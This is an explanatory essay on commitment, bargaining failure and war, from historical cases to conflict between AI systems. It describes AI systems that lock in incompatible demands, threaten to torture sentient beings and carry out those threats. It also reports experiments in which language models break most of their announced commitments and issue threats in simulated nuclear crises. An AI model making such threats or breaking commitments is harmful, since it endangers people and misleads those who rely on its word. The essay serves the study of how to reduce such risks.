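Suppose each player has $2.50. A player who has already bid $1.55 would rather jump to $2.50 than lose, because another 95 cents would secure the dollar. The opponent knows this and doesn't challenge a bid of $1.55. By the same reasoning, a player who has bid 60 cents would jump to $1.55 if challenged. The first player can therefore open with 60 cents, and the second stays out. The opening bid works much like one of Schelling's commitments, because the opponent can see in advance that the money already spent makes it worthwhile for the bidder to continue.

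Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, found more bidding strategies in O'Neill's game. He also studied a version without a minimum raise, in which bidders can keep outbidding each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the price gradually stops rising. Ødegaard and Zheng note that moderate escalation can return even with limited budgets if the bidders have private information. In an arms race or a border dispute, states seldom know each other's limits as exactly as O'Neill's bidders do.

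Two other papers argue that unlimited escalation can be rational. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) rejects the claim that refusing to bid is the only equilibrium in an auction with no upper limit. *The risk of divergence* (2015) illustrates the argument with a simpler game, in which the player who quits gets 0 and the other gets 1. The game has an equilibrium in which one player always continues and the other is willing to quit. If each player believes it is the one who always continues, neither ever stops.

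Each player in this argument keeps raising only because it expects the other to give in soon, so neither is inflexible. The argument shows that such expectations can be logically consistent at every step, but a player who has watched an opponent raise fifty times has good reason to doubt that the next raise will be the last.

### The Ohio Valley and the Sino-Indian border

Baliga and Sjöström compare two historical wars to a car crash in a game of chicken. One grew out of the British and French rivalry in the Ohio Valley. The historian Patrice Higonnet, whose account they rely on, wrote that neither government "wanted to come to blows". The forts that both governments built in the valley plausibly served to commit them. Schelling observed that stationing even a small force where it can't escape strengthens a commitment to resist.

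But forts take time to build and are easy to see. Although news crossed the Atlantic slowly, the two governments knew more about each other's moves than Schelling's letter writers did.

How well the war fits the model also depends on whether the governments could still back down when their local commanders started the fighting. If they couldn't, they were already committed, and the commanders only determined when those commitments led to war. If they could, the fighting itself created the commitments, and more cautious commanders might have prevented the war. Baliga and Sjöström's brief account doesn't settle this. In their model, chance determines whether an attempt to commit succeeds, so they can treat the commanders' actions as part of that chance. But this makes it hard to distinguish mutual commitment from an accident that nobody could reverse afterwards.

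The war between China and India in October and November 1962 fits the model less well. According to the political scientist Steven Hoffmann, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, Chinese and Indian security personnel competed to move into frontier regions that both countries claimed. The two governments had never agreed on border markings or jurisdiction, so incidents were bound to occur. India hardened its position after a major incident near Aksai Chin, a disputed plateau at the western end of the border.

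Both countries placed troops on disputed ground, as the two sides in Baliga and Sjöström's model may do to commit themselves. But where a border is undefined, two patrols can also collide by misjudgement rather than deliberate commitment, because each believes it is on its own side. India's position also hardened in response to events. This fits Fearon's account of crises, in which retreat becomes harder as a confrontation goes on, better than a model in which both sides commit themselves before either knows what the other has done.

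Hoffmann wrote that the conflict spiral had "a momentum of its own". This describes how the crisis grew, but it doesn't explain why either government finally chose war over compromise. Patrols can clash by accident, but a war continues for weeks only if governments decide to keep fighting. To show that both governments were inflexibly committed by then, we would need evidence that each considered retreat worse than war.

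Both cases also depend on the judgement that neither government wanted a war, and such judgements are often disputed. Baliga and Sjöström cite the debate over Germany's aims in the First World War as an example of how hard it is to discern motives. They also mention wars that the historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed to an aggressor underestimating the other side's willingness to fight. Frederick the Great, for example, invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, apparently expecting to take it without a serious war. If Austria was still free to give way and chose to resist, only one side had committed itself, and better information about Austria's resolve might have prevented the war.

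## Conflict between committed AI systems as a source of extreme suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Some researchers fear that powerful AI systems could cause such suffering if they bound themselves to incompatible demands and then carried out threats against each other. The concern comes chiefly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce suffering risks from AI. In 2021 it wrote that several risks of deliberately caused suffering were among the largest when the amount of suffering is multiplied by its probability.

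The argument has four premises. Powerful AI systems may be able to bind themselves, or the successors they build, in ways that others can verify. Several systems may then lock in demands that cannot all be met. The resulting conflict may include threats against whatever the other side values, which could include the welfare of sentient beings. The harm could be astronomical, because such systems may control far more resources than anyone does today.

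### How an AI system could bind itself

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had no way to bind herself to the threat, but an AI system might bind itself by altering its own code. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a system that deploys a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. A system that can rewrite its own code may also be able to change it back, so the commitment is firmer if the system cannot modify the subagent.

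One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so we should expect the same of AI systems. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems could make commitments that are more devastating and easier to believe, and that some would be harder to retaliate against. He also doubts that concern for reputation would restrain them as much as it restrains people. A system that doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents has less reason to worry about looking weak. These arguments show only that AI systems might behave worse than people.

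The power to commit can also prevent conflict. Two systems could each promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise, which would solve the enforcement problem behind many of the wars Fearon describes. Clifton therefore considers it unclear whether making AI systems better at commitment would reduce the losses from conflict overall (*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better.

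### Two demands of 60 percent

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the danger with two AI systems competing for a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it, but the other system needs time to verify this. Both may therefore lock in 60 percent before either sees what the other has done. Their demands would then total 120 percent, and neither successor could lower its own. Schelling's letter writers fail to make a sale for the same reason.

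The risk depends on how long verification takes and how much the systems hurry. Suppose each system locks in its demand at a random moment during the same 24 hours, unless it has already seen the other's demand, in which case it settles for 40 percent. They clash about 23 percent of the time if verification takes three hours, and about 8 percent if it takes one. But if both rush to be first and commit within the first hour, they clash every time, even with one-hour verification.

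Each system could instead demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts this would solve the problem. If system B knows that system A will back down, B can lock in 90 percent and leave A with 10. A may therefore decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

### The commitment race

Kokotajlo explains why AI systems might rush to commit. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats or give in to them whenever they expect to benefit. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other, so each has an incentive to commit as soon as possible.

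Which agent counts as first, in this sense, depends on how much each has learned about its opponent when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose that A studies B's design and works out that B will insist on 80 percent. A then does best to accept 20 percent, even if B has not acted yet. If A had instead committed to demanding half without studying B, a B that studied A would have had to adapt. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it studies the other, or even before it thinks carefully about the situation, although both would benefit if they both learned more first.

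Committed AI systems can clash even when neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

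Two such standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose that A and B divide 100 units of a resource, and that B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B follows Nash's, their demands of 67 and 50 add up to 117. Each thinks its own demand is fair and is committed to punishing the other's.

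Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this will happen by default. He writes that he is not certain it is a big problem, but that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought.

### Would capable systems foresee the clash?

A system clever enough to bind its successors should also realise that its rivals may be doing the same. It may still gamble on a greedy demand, as the uncertain state does in Fearon's account. Suppose A thinks that B will either settle for 40 of a prize of 100 or has already committed to demanding 60. If A would lose only the prize in a clash, it does better to demand 60 than 40 whenever it is more than two thirds sure that B will settle. If B is equally confident that A will settle, both demand 60 and they clash.

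But if a clash would also do 1,000 of damage to A, A should demand 60 only if it is more than 98 percent sure that B will settle for 40. A possible catastrophic conflict therefore gives a careful agent a strong reason to make modest demands. This is a serious objection to the argument, because capable agents have the most reason to avoid the scenarios that would cause the most suffering.

Kokotajlo replies that agents would weigh this danger, but that the race would still push them to commit much earlier than would otherwise be best. At that point, they might not yet be wise enough to judge it correctly. He also considers the objection that a system foolish enough to fall for such reasoning would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

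Clifton adds that agents can act rationally on what they believe and still misjudge each other. He keeps Fearon's two mechanisms but lists miscoordination as a separate cause of conflict, with incompatible commitments as its central example. He also describes unforgiving agents, which are inflexible by nature and would punish an opponent forever rather than accept less than their preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but he warns that training could produce milder versions. If developers select the system that performs best relative to its opponents, a system can improve its chances of being selected by harming its opponents.

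*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the idea that agents need to hurry. It concerns artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AIs far more capable than people, that are in distant parts of the universe and bargain without contact by simulating each other. The post argues that each side can refuse to simulate the other until it has thought for as long as it likes and fixed its own demand. Both would expect the other to do this, so each would have reason to ask for about half.

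The author also proposed a rule for small misjudgements. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it. As an extra penalty, it also destroys half a percent of the prize, out of the other's share, for every percent by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 percent, each ends up with 47. Without the extra penalty, a side could demand 70 percent in the hope that the other had asked for only 30, and lose nothing if it was wrong. The rule works much worse when the demands overlap more. If both sides demand 60 percent, each ends up with 20 and the other 60 is destroyed.

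Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, which had assumed that a superintelligence would never yield to an opponent that had made itself inflexible. A superintelligence could do better by yielding to opponents that became inflexible without knowing it would make this exception. It would get something instead of nothing, and the exception wouldn't encourage others to imitate them. But if superintelligences reason this way, agents may gain by becoming inflexible without knowing how their opponents will respond, and the race may return. The author still thought the penalty rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

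### Would readable source code remove the delay?

AI systems might be able to inspect each other far more thoroughly than states can. Clifton suggests that they could give each other copies of themselves to examine, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. This would make it much harder to bluff about resolve or break a promise. In the 60 percent example, it might reduce the delay from hours to a fraction of a second.

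Clifton argues that incompatible commitments would remain a problem even if agents could read each other's code, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Reading an opponent's code reveals its commitment only if the opponent has already made one. The race to commit first also gives an agent a reason to lock in its own demand before reading the opponent's code.

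Inspection may also be difficult. An AI system that stops to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight may require resource-intensive simulations, and an inspector would also need to know that the copy being simulated was genuine. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments that require agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement them incompatibly.

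### Errors that early systems or their developers could lock in

Even if mature AI systems would avoid such clashes, they might inherit commitments from less capable ones. Clifton points out that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect opponents or anticipate future disputes. At that stage, they might be no better than people at avoiding war. But a system too limited to foresee a clash may also be too weak to cause astronomical harm, so its mistakes are most dangerous if they bind its more powerful successors.

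Developers could make similar mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a company with a seemingly sensible rule that its AI system may not change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not change its values even to protect those values from threats. The Center wants to keep such options open, especially safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave each at least as well off. It expects advanced AI systems to use these improvements by default, but is not confident enough to rely on that.

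Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers are better placed than their AI systems to solve the problem. They could design separate systems not to fight each other, or build a single joint system. Torges thinks a joint system looks better from an altruistic point of view, but sees at least weak reasons why developers might prefer separate ones.

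### Would aligned systems make such threats?

An AI system would be indifferent to suffering under most goals it might have. A system that wants only to make paperclips, for example, has no reason to prefer a world with suffering people to one with no people. Conflict can give it a reason, because a threat works by endangering something the target values. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* illustrates this with a paperclip maker that threatens to simulate people and torture them unless they make paperclips for it.

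An aligned AI system does what its developers or users want. If those people are humane, their system would presumably not threaten to torture anyone, so aligning more systems should reduce the number of potential threateners. But alignment doesn't protect a system from threats made by others, and a system that cares about sentient beings is a natural target for threats to harm them. If the target is committed to not giving in and the threatener is committed to following through, the threat is carried out. Kokotajlo remarks that if a well-intentioned AI system ended up in fights like this, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

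An aligned system could also make threats if its users wanted it to. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that progress on alignment could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology, but he also thinks an unaligned system might be especially willing to start conflicts that lead to large-scale suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) concludes that aligning AI systems with their operators' intentions is not enough to prevent conflicts that the operators would not endorse. Alignment may still reduce the danger, but this conclusion doesn't establish how much would remain.

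Human wars sometimes stay within limits, such as sparing civilians or treating prisoners well. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such limits depend on similarities that each side expects the other to respect. AI systems may not have civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides could find it hard to agree on what to spare. Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humanity, and he attributes much of the danger to poor information and shifts in power rather than clashing commitments. But two AI systems with very different designs might also struggle to agree on limits.

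### Ruin and suffering are different outcomes

In another example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and when they fail to agree, the second triggers a doomsday device. This is ruin, because both lose everything they wanted. But if the device kills everyone at once, little suffering follows. A conflict is a suffering risk only if it could leave very many beings alive and in pain, or create new ones that suffer.

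DiGiovanni suggests that space settlement and digital minds could make such numbers possible. Software is easy to copy, so a powerful system might create far more minds than have ever lived on Earth. The strongest objection to this claim about scale is that nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer, and theories of consciousness disagree. Biological beings could suffer on other planets too, but creating them in large numbers would probably take more time and resources. DiGiovanni offers factory farming as a precedent for a rapid increase in suffering. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Because that suffering is a side effect of producing food, it shows how quickly suffering can grow but not that anyone would create it as a threat.

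Whether ruin or suffering deserves more attention depends on one's theory of value. Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100, human extinction 0 and a future full of suffering −100, and that extinction has a 10 percent chance and the future of suffering a 0.1 percent chance. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally. Relative to a flourishing future, they would calculate an expected loss of 10 from the risk of extinction and 0.2 from the risk of suffering, so they would treat extinction as more urgent. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would count no loss from extinction and an expected loss of 0.1 from the risk of suffering, so only the second risk would matter to them.

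Many people hold views in between. Some think it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one. On this view too, a future full of suffering is far worse than an empty one. DiGiovanni argues that people who are unsure which moral theory is right have some reason to prioritise suffering risks, because most theories agree that severe suffering is bad. Others reply that such people should first ensure humanity survives, so that it has time to find out which theory is right.

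No suffering risk from AI conflict has ever materialized, so estimates of its probability have no direct evidence behind them. DiGiovanni mentions this lack of evidence as one reason to think suffering risks very improbable. Another is that most agents would rather use their resources for something else. He judges the worst suffering risks much less likely than human extinction. The case for taking them seriously rests on theory, historical comparison and the size of the possible harm. Multiplying an enormous harm by a probability that is little more than a guess can lead to almost any conclusion about how much the risk matters.

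### Experiments with AI bargainers

Researchers have begun to test how current language models bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that it is unclear how well evidence from these models will apply to future systems. The experiments are still useful for checking whether AI systems make incompatible demands, keep their commitments and yield to threats.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the Nash demand game. In that game, Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent of the prize, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models from different developers played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent. The combined demands of two models at the top of that range would exceed the prize by only 2 percent on average, although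 individual demands could clash more often than the averages suggest.

How often a model cooperated in other games did not predict how much it demanded when bargaining, so a developer can't assume that a cooperative model will make modest demands. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

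Instructions and spending limits can make models more rigid. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. In one negotiation where both had aggressive roles, they adjusted their bids but failed to reach a feasible division in five rounds. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models acting as buyers often kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Such deadlocks were most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Low budgets also helped buyers win larger price reductions on average, with a gap of nearly 9 percent between the best and worst budget settings. A spending limit thus improved the terms of successful deals and increased the risk of failure, as Schelling would expect of a commitment.

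Models can also become more demanding near a deadline. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports negotiations between two GPT-5.1 agents limited to six messages. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer near the deadline, and in 13 of those 17 the agent asked for more than it had before. With only coarse information, 5 of 30 included a final offer, and in 2 of those 5 the agent asked for more. Agents may ask for more near the deadline because the other side can only accept or reject an offer made in the last message. But the amount of information also affected which negotiations reached that point unresolved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

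AI models often break the commitments they announce. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often this happened over ten rounds of several games. In the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order something expensive, the GPT model broke its commitments 97 percent of the time, the Llama model 98 percent and the Claude model 27 percent. In a game about overusing a shared resource, the Llama model was the most reliable and broke only 10 percent. These agents were free to abandon their commitments, so the results are limited evidence about systems that bind themselves through code. But they suggest that an AI system would need such a mechanism before others had reason to believe its demands.

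Threats by current models also fail more often than they succeed. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises and made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27 percent), though it might have done so anyway in some of them, and held its position or escalated in the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, about seven times as many as Claude, but Claude's actions matched its threats more closely. Their threats succeeded immediately at similar rates, 27 percent for GPT-5.2 and 29 percent for Claude, although opponents did consider a model's past willingness to act when judging whether to believe it. Systems that could not back down would have had to carry out many of these threats.

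## Ways to keep a fixed demand and still avoid ruin

Before an agent commits to a demand it will never lower, it may still be able to choose what happens if the other side refuses. Two such agents can fail to agree without going to war or carrying out a threat. Researchers have therefore looked for commitments that leave both demands in place and change only what happens when they conflict.

### A commitment that lapses

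The simplest idea is a commitment that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out, a rival that knows about the exception can exploit it by making high demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that such exceptions can even lead to the clash they were meant to prevent.

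In one example, two people let their AI assistants choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person writes instructions without seeing the other's, and the assistants read both sets before they choose. An assistant with firm instructions always picks its owner's favourite slot. One with yielding instructions does the same unless the other assistant is firm, in which case it picks the other owner's favourite.

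Suppose the first person thinks the second is equally likely to write firm or yielding instructions. Firm instructions would earn the first person 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Yielding instructions would earn 1 against a firm assistant and nothing against a yielding one, or 0.5 on average. They earn nothing in the second case because two yielding assistants each insist on their own slot. Firm instructions are better whenever the other side has more than a one in four chance of yielding. If both people think the other's chance of yielding is that high, both write firm instructions and the meeting never happens.

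The assistants can read each other's instructions only once they can no longer change their own. An exception to a fixed demand is safe only if the other side can't gain by triggering it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, found a way to make a clash less harmful without changing the bargaining. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that knows more about strategy. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An army is always worth having, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5, so both commissions would raise armies. If both also demanded the desert, the countries would fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each.

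The parliaments could instead tell both commissions not to raise an army. If both then demanded the desert, there would be no war, and the outcome would be worth 1 to each country. But the parliaments would also agree to reward their commissions as if that outcome were worth −3.

| Decision | Value to the two countries, with armies | Value by which the commissions are paid, without armies | Real value to the two countries, without armies |
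|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. If the countries had armies, war would then break out one time in sixteen and each country could expect 0.75, compared with 1 without armies.

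The parliaments don't need to know how often their commissions would demand the desert, because the change makes no row of the table worse for either country and makes one better for both. They also don't have to agree on a fair division. Agreement might be impossible if each country expected to win the desert without a fight, because each would expect 2 and no outcome is worth more than 2 to the two countries combined.

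Each parliament's instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one. Otherwise, Aliceland could send an army against an unarmed Bobbesia and get a payoff of 5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more plausible for computer programs than for people, who might find an unarmed standoff less frightening than a war, and so play differently, even if their pay were the same.

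The two states with demands of 0.70 and 0.45 could also use a lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that parties who would otherwise go to war could tell their delegates to accept a lottery with the same odds as the war. As with Powell's lottery over an indivisible territory, both would do better than by fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a simulated war for the same purpose and mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Neither state has to lower its demand, but each has to write into its commitment that a lottery will replace the war. A state that has already bound itself to fight if offered less than 0.70 can't add this clause later.

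### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects the target of a threat. The target gives its successor an additional goal that the target itself does not value, so that a threatener can aim at that goal instead of the things the target values.

In the earlier example of a carried-out threat, A wanted B to accept 10 out of 100. If B refused, A would do something that left A 200 and B 800 worse off than under an equal split. When 10 percent of targets refused, A gained 16 on average and B lost 116. Suppose B's successor also hates giant copper cubes, which harm nobody. If the successor refuses the 10, A builds a cube and the prize goes undivided, which leaves A 190 and B only 50 worse off than under an equal split.

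If the successor yields to the threat of a cube as often as it would have to the original threat, A does slightly better by threatening to build a cube. A's average gain rises to 17, and B's average loss falls to 41. If A originally threatened to make sentient beings suffer, it now builds a cube instead.

The successor must not yield too easily. Suppose A would lose only 60 if its threat were refused, because the cube was cheap to build. A would then gain by threatening as long as fewer than two fifths of targets refused, compared with one sixth before, so B would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants the successor's response to depend on how much the threatener would lose. The successor should treat a cube threat on which A would lose 190 like an original threat on which A would lose 200. The small discount compensates A for the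 risk of making an unusual threat.

Only the target has to change its goals, although the threatener has to recognise the change and direct its threat at the new goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement unilateral if only one side has to give its representative different instructions. Needing only one side to change is an advantage over the agreement between the two parliaments, but the target's new goal doesn't help against a threatener that has already committed to the original harm.

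### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied agents that submit computer programs to bargain for them, and each program can read the other's code. A renegotiation program starts from a default, which is whatever its owner would have submitted otherwise. If the other program can also renegotiate and the two defaults would clash, each program proposes a better outcome. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

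The Center on Long-Term Risk applies renegotiation to its example of two agents that demand 50 and 80 percent of the influence over a successor's values. By default, the clash ends with a doomsday device. If both agents use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands as before and then propose that each try to seize control without doomsday devices. They still end up in conflict, but it is less destructive.

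An agent seems to lose nothing by using such a program. If the other program can't renegotiate, or if the proposals differ, the agent gets its default outcome. If the proposals match, it does at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent would be willing to renegotiate if it is certain that others won't treat it more harshly for being willing.

The two sides still have to propose the same improvement. In the meeting example, each could again insist on its own favourite slot, which would repeat the original clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

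They then ask what each agent can safely include in its set. In the meeting example, the first person can offer slot 3 because it gives the second person 1, the same as accepting slot 1 would. The second person therefore gains nothing by provoking a clash to reach slot 3. An offer that gave the second person 2 would be dangerous, because they would then have a reason to refuse slot 1.

Under their assumptions, each agent gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. If giving the whole prize to either side is efficient, no agent does worse than if it had conceded everything. In the example of the carried-out threat, conceding the prize would leave each side 50 worse off than an equal split, so the guarantee limits their joint loss to 100 instead of 1,000.

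The guarantee may achieve no more than this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents whose interests partly conflict can always fail to improve on it. Two states that expect 0.50 and 0.25 from war gain nothing from a promise that neither will get less than 0. The guarantee helps most when fighting is worse than surrender.

It also depends on strong conditions. Agents must be able to read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. Each must also be certain that offering the minimum won't make the other bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this last assumption reasonable, since the offer gives the other side no more than it could get by conceding.

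The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because an agent that fears exploitation might refuse to study its opponents closely, check only whether they renegotiate at all, and demand more from those that do. The Center also found a flaw in the published method, which offers the minimum to any program that uses the same procedure, however aggressively it bargains. An opponent therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not confirmed it.

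It also hasn't settled what happens when one agent commits first. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't require simultaneous commitments, but an agent that commits first may influence what the other commits to.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Agents may become greedier if they know that a clash will do less harm. In an earlier example, A was unsure whether B would settle for 40 out of 100 or had already committed to 60. If a clash would do A 1,000 of damage, A had to be more than 98 percent sure that B would settle before demanding 60, but if A would lose only the prize, it had to be only two thirds sure.

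Suppose A is 90 percent sure and is right about the odds. Without a safe Pareto improvement, A demands 40 and the two never clash. With an improvement that removes the 1,000 of damage, A demands 60 and gets 54 on average. They now clash one time in ten, and each time B loses the 60 it would otherwise have received. B is worse off because conflict has become less damaging, so it has a reason to refuse the arrangement.

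The Center on Long-Term Risk says that an agent's demands must not rise because of the arrangement, and offers two candidate definitions of this requirement. Under participation independence, agent A demands the same amount whether or not agent B takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that B would not take part.

A could satisfy the first condition but fail the second. Suppose A expects B to take part and so binds itself to demand 60 in every case, although it would have demanded 40 if it had known that B would refuse. B can't lower A's demand by refusing now. But A has already raised its demand because it expected any clash to be mild, and if B does refuse, the two may still end up in the more destructive kind of conflict.

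In the setting DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, and under their assumptions about beliefs, the first condition is enough for agents to want to take part. The Center has not established whether the second condition is also necessary. The second would be harder to meet, because expectations can affect decisions long before any bargaining begins. The Center quotes Oesterheld's worry about a person who plans to hand his resources to an AI system in twenty years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because he knows he will use surrogate goals.

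The order of decisions matters for the same reason. An agent that already hates copper cubes has a reason to avoid demands that might provoke someone to build one. If it sets its demand before adopting the surrogate goal, it can be reckless, because it doesn't care about the cubes yet. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments.

### Promises that outsiders can check

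A surrogate goal works only if the other side is sure the agent really wants to avoid something harmless. The other side might confirm this by inspecting an AI system's code, but it can't inspect a government in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rest on promises about visible actions, so that anyone can check afterwards whether the parties kept them.

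In one example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. Before doing either, they agree to play a token game in which each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and they turn the papers over together. The papers have no direct effect, but the countries have promised in advance what they will do for each result, using a lottery where necessary.

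| Choices | Payoffs without the token game | Average payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so each country has the same reasons as before to choose one option over the other. If both write "navy", each gets −4 on average, because they toss a coin to decide between a real naval clash, worth −10 to each, and joint control of the passage, worth 2 to each.

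War is still possible because the token game has to preserve the original incentives. If the countries replaced every clash with joint control, they would have less to fear from writing "navy" and might write it more often. So they must be willing to fight a real war if the coin toss results in one.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games to players who can also pay each other. In its game of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and if only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never do this voluntarily, because swerving is always better for him. But if he concedes and the first driver pays him 3, they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar changes to the other outcomes,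 two drivers who both choose to dare crash only five times in twelve.

Players can sometimes find an improvement only if they can destroy part of their own payoff, because a single rule has to link all the old payoffs to the new ones. If the only available outcome is better than the rule allows, the players can destroy the excess.

The rule also limits what token games can do. Suppose A's victory and B's victory are both efficient, as when either side could take the whole prize without waste. Neither outcome can be improved for one player without making it worse for the other, so both must stay as they are. A rule that multiplies a payoff by one number and adds another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it leaves all of them unchanged. The outcome of a clash therefore can't improve, even if players can destroy part of their payoff.

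Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the players create a financial contract whose value depends on the result of the token game, and sell it to someone with no stake in the dispute. Under mild assumptions, this makes an improvement possible in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods on randomly generated games, where their additions, especially payments, made improvements much more frequent and larger. But random games are not a sample of real disputes, and two states on the brink of war might struggle to find a buyer for such a contract.

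### Refusing unfair offers with a set probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a rule that a bargainer can follow alone, without changing its goals or making a prior agreement. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 10, and the other can accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get 0. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep 6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6.

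The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to offer an even split. The responder expects about 3.33, whereas it would get 4 if it always accepted. It gives up about 0.67 on average to make greedy offers unprofitable. If the proposer wanted to keep 9, the responder would accept with probability just under 5/9.

The rule is also meant for agents who sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player thinks it deserves 6. The proposer asks for 6, but the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts with a probability just under two thirds. The table shows what happens when both players overestimate their own share by the same amount.

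| What each thinks it deserves | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 96% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 43% | 3 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
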